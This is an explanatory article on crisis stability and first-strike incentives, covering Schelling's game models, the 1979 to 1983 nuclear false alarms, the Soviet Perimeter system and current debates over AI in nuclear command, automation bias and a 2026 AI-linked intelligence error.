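# Crisis stability and first-strike incentives in AI and nuclear command systems

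## 1958 to 1960: Schelling's model of how fear of attack can cause an attack

Crisis stability, also called first-strike stability, is the condition in which neither side in a crisis between armed rivals has a reason to attack first, even if each fears that the other may. This concept in nuclear deterrence theory took its usual form in the United States between 1958 and 1960, mainly in the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote for the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute funded by the US Air Force.

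Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either could fire in what he regards as self-defence. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could end up at war in this way, with a small temptation to strike growing as each allowed for the other's fear. He reprinted the paper as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

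A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or cripple the other side's nuclear forces before that side uses them. It relies on counterforce targeting, which means aiming at weapons and command systems instead of cities. A country has a second-strike capability if it could absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. A government makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent, and a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when there is no imminent threat. Both of Schelling's models are about pre-emption, and his burglar pre-empts if he fires. Strategic stability usually covers both crisis stability and the absence of pressure to build more arms, although *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling's legacy, finds that no clear definition ever emerged.

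### Strike or wait

In the first model, two players each choose between attacking and holding back. Joint restraint is worth 1 to each player, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. As long as h is below 1, both players prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, so neither has a reason to attack if it expects the other to hold back.

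Schelling then added a probability P that a player attacks when it should not. He did not specify the cause, which could be irrationality, a secret preference for war, or an accidental launch. Both players know the value of P for each side.

The stability condition follows in a few steps. Take a player who puts the rival's chance of attacking at P. Waiting brings 1 if the rival holds back and −h if the rival attacks, for an expected value of (1 − P) − Ph. Attacking brings h if the rival holds back and 0 if the rival attacks too, for an expected value of (1 − P)h, which is h − Ph. The term Ph appears on both sides and cancels. Waiting is better when

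P < 1 − h.

A player's own chance of attacking by mistake scales this comparison without changing its direction, so only the rival's P affects the choice. Schelling also expressed the condition as a requirement that the odds of an attack, P/(1 − P), stay below the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting, which here is (1 − h)/h.

Schelling's worked figures include the players' own mistakes. When P is the same for both players, a policy of waiting is worth (1 − P)² to each, because the gains and losses from one-sided mistakes offset each other. Deciding to attack a waiting rival is worth (1 − P)h. The last line of the table applies the same formulas to a larger gain from surprise.

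| Gain from surprise, h | Chance of a mistaken attack, P | Limit on P | Value of waiting | Value of attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.72 | Both attack |

With P at 0.8 the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though joint attack gives each of them 0 and joint restraint would give each 0.04. Restraint also collapses when h rises to 0.9, but for a different reason. A weapon that makes surprise more rewarding can turn a risk that both sides had been living with into one that neither can accept, even if neither has become more erratic or hostile.

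One untrustworthy player is enough to produce this result. Suppose that h is 0.5 and that P is 0.8 for the erratic side and 0.2 for the steadier one. The steadier side expects −0.14 from waiting and 0.10 from attacking, so it attacks. The erratic side would do better under joint restraint (0.46) than by attacking (0.40), but it can predict its rival's attack, so it attacks too and both get 0.

### Why hidden and protected forces help

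An attempt at surprise may fail. If Q is the chance that it succeeds, the expected gain falls from h to Qh, and the condition becomes P < 1 − Qh. In the earlier case where restraint collapsed, h was 0.9 and P was 0.2. If a surprise attack has an even chance of working, attacking is worth 0.36 and waiting is worth 0.64, so both sides wait again. When Q is low, restraint can hold even between governments that would prefer a victory to no war. With h at 1.5 and Q at 0.4, it holds for any P below 0.4.

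This is the case for putting missiles on submarines or in underground silos. An attacker is less likely to destroy such forces, which lowers Q, and the weapons that survive can retaliate, which lowers h. Having nuclear weapons does not guarantee either effect. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence is not automatic, because a force must be able to survive a first strike to deter one. He listed six things a retaliatory force must do: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there and destroy its targets.

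Schelling also concluded from Q that a government can gain by giving up its own capacity for surprise. Suppose h is again 0.5, and P is 0.6 for one side and 0.2 for the other. The side facing the more erratic rival expects 0.20 from attacking and 0.12 from waiting, so it attacks. Its rival foresees this, and both get 0. If that side could not surprise anyone, attacking would be worth 0 and waiting 0.08, so it would wait. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same reasoning, a government might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, provided the enemy can see the result.

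### Fear does not compound between calculating players

In Schelling's first model, the outcome is either restraint, with only the original risk of a mistake, or certain attack. He had expected a spiral, in which the two probabilities would raise each other until a modest risk on each side became a large one.

This result follows from what the players know. If both values of P are below the limit, each player can see that the other has no reason to pre-empt, so there are no grounds for a second or third layer of fear. If one value is above the limit, the player facing it attacks at once, and further layers make no difference. Schelling got the same result when the players moved in turn, with each turn representing one more round of "he thinks I think".

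The version with turns shows why a long crisis is dangerous, since small risks accumulate. If h is 0.5 and a rival has a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake at each turn, the accumulated chance passes the limit of 0.5 once the rival has fourteen turns left. A player who foresees this attacks at the first opportunity.

If a nervous householder's finger tightens on the trigger as he grows more frightened, and the burglar's does the same when he notices, a shot becomes more likely on both sides without either man deciding to fire. Schelling accepted that people behave this way but regarded it as physiology. Later analysts gave psychology more weight. Davis (1989), in *Studying first-strike stability with knowledge-based models of human decisionmaking*, treated fear, fatalism and a leader's general outlook as causes of a first strike, alongside the design of forces. Schelling wanted a mechanism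 by which calculating governments could behave like the nervous householder, and he found one in the warning system.

### The warning system as a source of nerves

The risk that fear of an attack could cause one was a topical concern. By late 1957 the US Strategic Air Command was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert (Wilson 2019, *Keynes Goes Nuclear*). In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how American bombers launched on a false alarm might meet Soviet bombers over the Arctic, and each fleet would conclude that the other side had attacked.

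A warning system can miss an attacking bomber, so the government does nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber, so the government "retaliates" against a country that has not attacked. Spending more on the system may reduce both errors, but the operators of a given system can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. The Soviet officer on duty during the 1983 false alarm faced this trade-off, and designers of AI early warning systems face it now.

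Schelling wrote R for the reliability of the warning system, the probability that it identifies a real attack in time, and B for the probability that a false alarm triggers a mistaken attack. B rises with R. A third quantity, A, is the probability of an unprovoked attack unrelated to warning. A side's total probability of attacking when it should not is then A + B − AB, which replaces the fixed P in the first model. A surprise attack succeeds only when the victim's system misses it, so its expected gain is (1 − R)h.

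Each government now has something to adjust other than a yes or a no. It watches how dangerous the other side is and sets its own system so that a little more sensitivity would cost as much in mistaken wars as it would save in surprise attacks. The adjustment runs as follows:

1. One side comes to think that an attack is more likely.
2. It lowers the amount of evidence that its officers need before they act, which raises R and, with it, B.
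3. The other side now faces a rival that is more likely to attack by mistake, and lowers its own standard of evidence.
4. That gives the first side a reason to lower its standard again.

Whether the process converges depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each side adds half a percentage point to its own risk of a mistaken attack for every point the other adds, the product of the two reactions is 0.25, and an initial increase of one point on one side grows to 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3 points. If each adds 0.9 of a point, the product is 0.81 and the same increase grows to about 5.3 points. Schelling called the system stable in both cases. If the product is 1 or more, the adjustments do not converge, and he called the system explosive. He also found that the best setting for R and the resulting false alarms rise steeply as the danger nears the point at which restraint would fail anyway.

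Wilson later solved the equations for one set of illustrative values and drew the graph that Schelling had only described. The curves for the two sides cross twice, but only one crossing is stable, meaning that the two sides return to it after a disturbance. The values were arbitrary, with false-alarm risks of 40 per cent or more, so the graph illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate any real danger. A side can also have reason to make its own system less sensitive when its rival has much better warning, because the rival is then harder to surprise and a mistaken attack on it would do the attacker more harm.

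The two governments could do better by agreement. If they had to use identical systems and posed the same basic risk A, both would be best off with no warning at all, because there would be no false alarms. Schelling saw two obstacles. The conclusion fails if h is above 1, because an attack certain to achieve surprise would then be worth more than peace. Also, neither side can check the other's settings, which consist largely of how long its officers would wait to be sure in a future emergency. He thought it more practical to improve the equipment on both sides, with the richer side paying if necessary.

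A better warning system gives fewer false alarms at any given level of detection, but its operators do not have to keep the old level. If the new equipment changes how many extra false alarms come with each further gain in detection, each side may choose a setting that produces more false alarms than before. Schelling called such changes "perverse innovations". Each government acts sensibly when it adopts one, but war between them becomes more likely.

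### What the models leave out

In *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, O'Neill (1990) called Schelling's analysis elementary, but also the first significant game model in the field. O'Neill noted that other authors left it untouched for many years. Theorists who later returned to the subject questioned how much the advantage of striking first explains.

In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that are completely stable even though striking first gives an advantage. He found four general conditions that together guarantee this stability. In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, he showed that the probability of a general nuclear exchange in such games is zero, then extended the analysis to more than two nuclear powers. With M powers, a crisis remains completely stable if a first strike makes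 sense only when the likelihood of war exceeds a threshold that is itself above (M − 1)/M. This fraction is one half for two powers, two thirds for three and eight ninths for nine, so the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of nuclear powers grows.

Powell's argument corrects a common reading of Schelling more than it contradicts him. In Schelling's first game, too, a positive h does no harm while P stays under the limit. Powell objects to analysts who infer instability from a first-strike advantage alone. His conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a crisis that breaks one of them may still be safe.

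Other work separates dangers that Schelling's P combines. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) distinguishes the incentive to use nuclear weapons first from leaders' ability to control escalation. Either a strong incentive or poor control can make a crisis dangerous without the other. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) finds that when players are risk-averse, toughness on one side provokes toughness on the other if the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, toughness tends to make the rival more cautious. The losses from nuclear war would be very large, which suggests that the spiral is a special case and that much depends on the size of h.

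The historical evidence for wars that nobody wanted is also weaker than the early strategists supposed. Their main examples were the mobilisations of July 1914 and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, most historians now think the First World War resulted from deliberate political choices, and American leaders knew well before December 1941 that their demands on Japan made war very likely. The same essay points to a tension between Schelling's models and his advice. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he recommended that President Kennedy plan any nuclear use as a way to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. This would deliberately raise the risk that, in his models, both sides need to keep low.

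Wilson raises a deeper objection, arguing that Schelling took the word "stability" from economics. Strategists usually treat stability as a property that deterrence has whenever both sides can retaliate. In the 1940s Schelling had built models of national income in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes, in which two quantities adjust to each other and a "multiplier" measures how far a disturbance spreads. The warning model has the same structure and the same test for equilibrium. In 1946 Schelling had described an economic system without a finite multiplier as "explosive", and in 1958 he used the same word for runaway fear of attack.

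The chronology supports Wilson. Schelling wrote the paper in London between February and April 1958, and it did not distinguish between first and second strikes. Wohlstetter had argued for protected forces for years without calling them stabilising, and the word first appears in his lecture notes in May 1958, just after Schelling's paper had circulated at RAND. By December Schelling had moved to RAND and was defining a stable balance as one in which neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. Schelling never recognised any link with his economics, so Wilson's argument rests on the resemblance between the models and the order of events.

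The argument is a good one about the history of the word, but it does less to weaken the case for protecting retaliatory forces. The condition P < 1 − Qh does not depend on Keynes, and a lower Q makes restraint easier whatever the result is called. However, the December 1958 definition refers only to weapons and leaves out the subject of the previous spring's model, which was sensors and the people who have to decide what a signal means. Two countries with perfectly secure missiles would meet the later definition, but they could still go to war after mistaking a flock of seagulls for an attack if either tended to fire before it was sure.

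## 1960s to 1991: short warning times and automatic retaliation

Ballistic missiles cut the time a government had to decide whether a warning was real. A bomber took hours to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and its base could call it back. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, a missile from a submarine off the coast takes less, and nobody can recall either. In Schelling's warning model, each side chooses how much evidence its officers should wait for. Once both sides had missiles, waiting for more evidence could leave no time to act.

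### From the first signal to a launch order

The term NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications, covers the sensors, links, people and procedures through which a government warns and orders its nuclear forces. A decision to launch before the enemy's missiles land has to pass through four steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines, and radars pick up the warheads later. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, put the Soviet Union's warning time at up to 15 minutes with radar alone and perhaps 30 with satellites.
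2. Officers judge whether the signal is real. In the US false alarm of November 1979 this took just under six minutes.
3. The head of state hears the assessment and decides. Common estimates give a US president ten minutes or less.
4. The order goes to the missile crews, which takes a few minutes more. In the United States a person had to activate this message, but the system then delivered it automatically, according to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

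The last three steps can take up most of a 30-minute flight, and a missile from a nearby submarine may not leave time for them. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a submarine missile launch off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but Odom said afterwards that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In other scenarios, leaders may have days or weeks to decide, as Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

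US officers assessed missile warnings through a series of escalating conference calls between four command centres. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs this process from declassified documents and a report to the Senate. In 1979 and 1980, officers held the lowest-level call, a Missile Display Conference, 1,500 to 2,000 times a year, and judged fewer than 100 of these events a year to be a possible threat to North America. The next call, a Threat Assessment Conference, brought in commanders up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could lead to airborne command posts taking off. The president joined only at the last stage, a Missile Attack Conference, which nobody had ever convened.

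Launch on warning means launching nuclear forces when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Its appeal depends on how much a government would lose by waiting. An attacker knows where missile silos are. *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), the RAND memoir of retired US Air Force general Glenn Kent, reprints his notional figures of 1,000 US silos and Soviet warheads that each had a 70 per cent chance of destroying one. One warhead per silo would destroy 700 silos, and two would destroy 910. A country's leaders are a much smaller target, and surviving missiles are useless if everyone with the authority to order retaliation is dead or the order cannot reach the crews. A government that launches on warning retaliates before it can lose its missiles or its ability to order their use. This makes a surprise attack less rewarding, but it also means a false alarm could start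 a war. Submarines at sea remove much of the pressure to launch early, although their crews still need an order.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 a display at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that ran the missile warning centre, showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles already in flight. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, according to a memoir by former CIA director Robert Gates quoted in the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted (2012). Brzezinski was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the warning was false.

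Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. Brown wrote that someone had accidentally fed a test attack scenario into the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the more familiar version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. In response, Brown forbade staff to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

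The officers had strong evidence that the display was wrong. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no submarine-launched missiles. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some of this data directly from the sensors, so officers there noticed the contradiction in less than a minute. They held a Threat Assessment Conference, rejected the warning and saw no need to bring in the president. Fighters and the national emergency command aircraft took off, but no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

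Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new Oko satellites. The system reported the launch of one US missile, then four more. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors. The satellites' designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background light, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite lined up.

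Petrov had less information than the Americans had in 1979. He doubted the alarm mainly because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing, as Physics Today reports. The lack of radar detections meant little at first, because the radars could detect a missile only about 15 minutes after the satellites did. He had better grounds for distrusting the satellites. He spent most of his time adjusting Oko's software, and the Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction.

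The false attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 was large enough to be real, but the sensors contradicted it. In 1983 a sensor caused the error, and the best clue was that the attack was too small. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would be larger would not have exposed the NORAD mistake. It would also have failed against a real strike by a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

### How close a false alarm comes to a launch

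Horowitz's claim that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine is doubtful, given the Soviet chain of command. At least three higher command centres stood between his bunker and a decision, and Soviet plans relied mainly on retaliating after absorbing an attack. If all of them had believed the alarm, the General Staff could have issued a preliminary command to make the forces ready, but it would probably still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching anything. Forden and colleagues are less sure, because they consider the launch arrangements of the time unclear.

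Brown took similar comfort from the 1979 alarm. Defending his own department, he told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade. Within seven months it failed again. In June 1980 a faulty 47-cent computer chip twice put false missile counts on US displays. On 3 June, about two minutes after the first false reading, Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear three minutes after the first reading. Officers at the Pentagon nevertheless escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference 21 minutes later, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command gave its bomber crews the same order on 6 June, although its officers already knew that the system was producing errors.

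Later stages can add to a mistake as well as correct it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* traces this to checklists written on the assumption that a Soviet attack could come at any minute. The officers could see sensor data showing no attack but still gave weight to a display of random numbers.

No alarm led to a launch, but that alone proves little about safety. US officers held at least three Threat Assessment Conferences between November 1979 and June 1980. One of them, in March 1980, concerned a real Soviet launch from the Kuril Islands. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that its possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Even if each conference had carried a one-in-five chance of nuclear war, an implausibly high figure, there would have been about a 50% chance that all three ended peacefully.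 A better argument for safety is that several separate checks had to fail before a false alarm could lead to a launch. This argument is weakest in an acute crisis, when officers at every level already expect an attack.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. In most of the accounts that Horowitz reviews, it would have worked as follows:

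1. The system detects signs of a nuclear attack.
2. It notifies the General Staff and waits for a response.
3. If none comes, it transfers the authority to launch to local commanders.
4. It fires communication rockets, which transmit the order to attack the United States.

Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic. In some, the system could have completed the whole sequence without people. In others, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis, and officers in a protected bunker took the final step. Horowitz writes that researchers also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

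The case for Perimeter is that a leader who knows retaliation is certain can wait before launching. Suppose a mistaken launch would do 100 units of harm and waiting through a real attack would do an extra 50, because the country might lose its ability to retaliate. Launching on an ambiguous warning then makes sense only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds 67 per cent. If Perimeter reduces the harm from waiting to 10, the chance must exceed 91 per cent. But because the Soviet government kept the system secret, Perimeter could make Soviet leaders more patient but could not discourage an American first strike.

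The argument against Perimeter is that it added another way to start a war by mistake. A mistaken launch required both a false detection and silence from the General Staff. These failures might well be related, because a single accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow could trigger the sensors and cut off the General Staff at the same time. The combined risk could then be higher than the one in a million expected from two unrelated failures that each had a one in a thousand chance. After such an explosion, the officers in the bunker, if they existed, would be the last safeguard, and they would have nobody to call. If Perimeter had both the switch and the bunker crew, as some accounts say, it looks like a reasonable substitute for launch on warning. Without them it would have been much more dangerous, because no one in Petrov's position could have stopped a launch.

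### The Kent and Thaler index

Launch on warning and Perimeter were both responses to the fear that a country's forces or leaders would not survive a first strike. In 1989 Kent and his RAND colleague David Thaler published *First-Strike Stability*, which presented an index of how much each side would gain by striking first. Kent used the term "first-strike stability" more narrowly than most writers, applying it only to the structure and readiness of the forces. He left out stress, bad information and misread intentions, which he did not think anyone could quantify.

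The index starts from the cost of a nuclear war to one side:

C = D(own) + λ[1 − D(enemy)]

Here D is the share of a country's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second term counts a failure to damage the enemy as a cost, and λ gives it less weight than damage at home. Kent set λ at 0.3, so if each side destroys 70 per cent of the other's assets, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The analyst works out C₁, the cost of striking first, and C₂, the cost of striking second, for both countries, and multiplies the two ratios:

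Index = (C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)

In the example below, the two sides have identical forces, the first striker always destroys 90 per cent of the other's assets, and only the strength of the retaliation changes.

| Damage from retaliation | C₁ | C₂ | C₁/C₂ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.43 | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Kent reasoned that the expected cost of waiting is C₂ multiplied by the probability that the other side attacks, so striking first has the lower expected cost only when that probability exceeds C₁/C₂. In the first row a leader would have to be 86 per cent sure of an attack, and in the second only 40 per cent. Multiplying the two ratios to get the index loses some of this information. Two ratios of 0.6 give the same index as ratios of 0.9 and 0.4, although in the second case one government is much closer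 to attacking.

Kent described the index as running from 0 to 1, but this holds only if the side that strikes first never fares worse than it would by striking second. Canavan's *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (1997) used a single ratio for two identical forces and found values well above 1 when the attacker's warheads were unlikely to destroy their targets. His model also shows why missiles with several warheads are a problem in vulnerable silos, since one hit can destroy all the warheads on a missile. With 1,000 missiles on each side and an attacker that chose its targets well, the ratio was about 0.6 for missiles with three warheads and reached 1 only for missiles with a single warhead.

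Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* that the US and Soviet forces of the 1980s gave neither side much reason to strike first. They warned that arms reductions could make matters worse if the remaining weapons were easier to destroy. Partial missile defences also usually lowered their index of first-strike stability, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

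Kent also advised leaders to send submarines to sea and ready their bombers early in a crisis, to make them harder to destroy. This raises the ratio, but the other side may see it as preparation for war and think an attack more likely, which the index doesn't measure. Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, thought the main lesson of such models, the value of forces that can survive an attack, was self-evident. He was more concerned that retaliatory forces might come to depend on a few centres for intelligence and control, which would give an enemy a new reason to strike first.

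## 2018 to 2026: AI in nuclear command and crisis advice

The computers behind the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 followed rules that programmers had written. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples, and it can do work that once needed an officer's or an analyst's judgement. Since about 2018 strategists have debated whether such software makes nuclear crises more or less stable. The effect depends largely on which steps a government uses it for, from the first signal to the launch order.

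| Place | What AI could do | What an error could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and warning | Pick out missile launches in satellite and radar data | A false alarm or a missed attack |
| Intelligence analysis | Combine images, intercepted signals and reports | A wrong belief about what an enemy is doing |
| Advice to leaders | Draft and compare possible responses | A list of options that leans towards escalation |
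| Communications security | Detect intruders and forged messages | A lost order or a false one |
| Launch | Release weapons without a person | A mistaken attack that nobody can stop |

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to speed up decisions, under human authority. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. The two are hard to separate, because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with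 AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to strikes, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

### Pledges of human control

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States promised in a 2022 paper for the United Nations to keep human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, but did not mention AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

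The US-China statement is not binding and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could use AI to interpret a warning or draft options without breaking it. The 2022 wording is broader, since "informing" a decision could include warning and intelligence. Governments have been reluctant to extend such language. The US State Department's draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI contained a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but Shanahan notes that the published version left it out.

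Such a pledge rules out a machine launching missiles by itself, but does less to prevent a person from approving whatever the machine reports.

### More time for leaders, or less

If software recognises a missile launch faster than officers can, a leader has longer to decide. US officers took almost six minutes to reject the false alarm of November 1979. Software that did the same work in one minute would have saved almost five. Horowitz argues that people under less time pressure think more deliberately, which could make a hasty launch on a false warning less likely.

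The extra minutes help only if people use them to check the warning. But a government could respond to better software by employing fewer watch officers or acting on weaker evidence. The software would then be one of Schelling's "perverse innovations", an improvement that makes war by mistake more likely.

The opposing argument starts with conventional war, where armed forces adopt AI partly to act before an opponent can respond. A government that fears losing such a war within days may also fear that it will have no time for a considered nuclear decision, or that an attack will kill its leaders before they can make one. It might then adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to launch on their own, which Horowitz calls pre-delegation.

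He adds, as a reason for doubt, that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and that a country losing on the battlefield can still retaliate. This is less reassuring if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on the conventional forces could then damage the nuclear ones.

AI could give a president five more minutes to judge a missile warning while also shortening the war that led up to it. The pressure to launch early would be greatest in a country whose missiles or leaders might not survive an attack, and a few extra minutes would do little to protect either.

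### Scarce data, false signals and automation bias

Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a machine-learning warning system largely on simulated ones. Tests would then measure how well the system recognised the attacks its designers had imagined. Data on false alarms are easier to find because sensors record harmless events every day, but they may still lack rare coincidences like the one that caused the Soviet satellite false alarm in 1983.

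Even with an accurate warning system, operators would find it difficult to judge whether an alarm was real. Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. In a crisis where the daily chance of attack is one in 100, the same alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. The daily chance of attack has to be estimated from intelligence and political judgement rather than sensor data, so an analyst who overestimates it could make a false alarm more convincing.

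An enemy could also feed the warning system false signals, known as spoofing, to hide a real launch or to make the system so unreliable that officers ignore it. A third party could try to make one country believe that another had attacked.

Human review is the usual safeguard, but it is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who monitored a task without an automated aid did better than people who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events it didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the US Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to attacks on friendly forces.

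Language models, the systems behind chatbots, may have a similar effect. Defense One (2026) reports research from Wharton, a US business school, in which users spent less and less time checking the models' answers and relied even on answers they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

The case against AI in warning systems can also be overstated. Tired, frightened or badly trained people make mistakes too, and armed forces have strong reasons to test their nuclear systems and keep control of them. Software that found sensor data contradicting a false alarm could help an officer in Petrov's position, though the officer would still need to know when to trust it.

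### Trust that runs ahead of performance, then behind it

Horowitz tries to reconcile the optimists and the pessimists by dividing the adoption of a technology into three periods:

1. In the automation bias period, people trust the technology more than its performance justifies. They may hand it warning tasks that it cannot do, or take chances in a crisis because they overrate their surveillance.
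2. In the trust gap period, the technology has improved but disappointment or accidents have made people wary. They may ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.
3. In the calibrated period, experience has brought trust into line with performance.

His example of a trust gap comes from the US Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. He thinks a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias. The most dangerous systems would be good enough for a government to deploy but still unreliable.

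Horowitz presents this as a conceptual model and says there is too little evidence to test it in the nuclear domain. The model's last period is also the hardest to reach in that domain. Soldiers can learn how far to trust a rifle by firing it thousands of times. Warning officers can learn from false alarms, but without real attacks they cannot learn how often their system would miss one. Software updates would make this learning harder, because experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

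Horowitz also claims that states confident of their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI, because they can safely wait. The United States decided to put a crew on its B-21 nuclear bomber. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed Russian underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon, although analysts dispute how close it is to deployment. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by automation, because they are less confident of their second-strike capability.

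These examples fit the claim, but other causes could also explain them. Russia has weaker conventional forces than the United States, and Horowitz also argues that autocrats may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn against them. If he is right about second-strike confidence, protecting a country's missiles also reduces its incentive to automate their use, while AI that could track submarines and mobile missiles would increase that incentive.

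### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four anonymous sources.

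According to Schuler's summary of the CNN story, an analyst at US Special Operations Command questioned a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to help write up the result in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like ordinary analysis.

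The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the intelligence and found the chatbot's error. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report had "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

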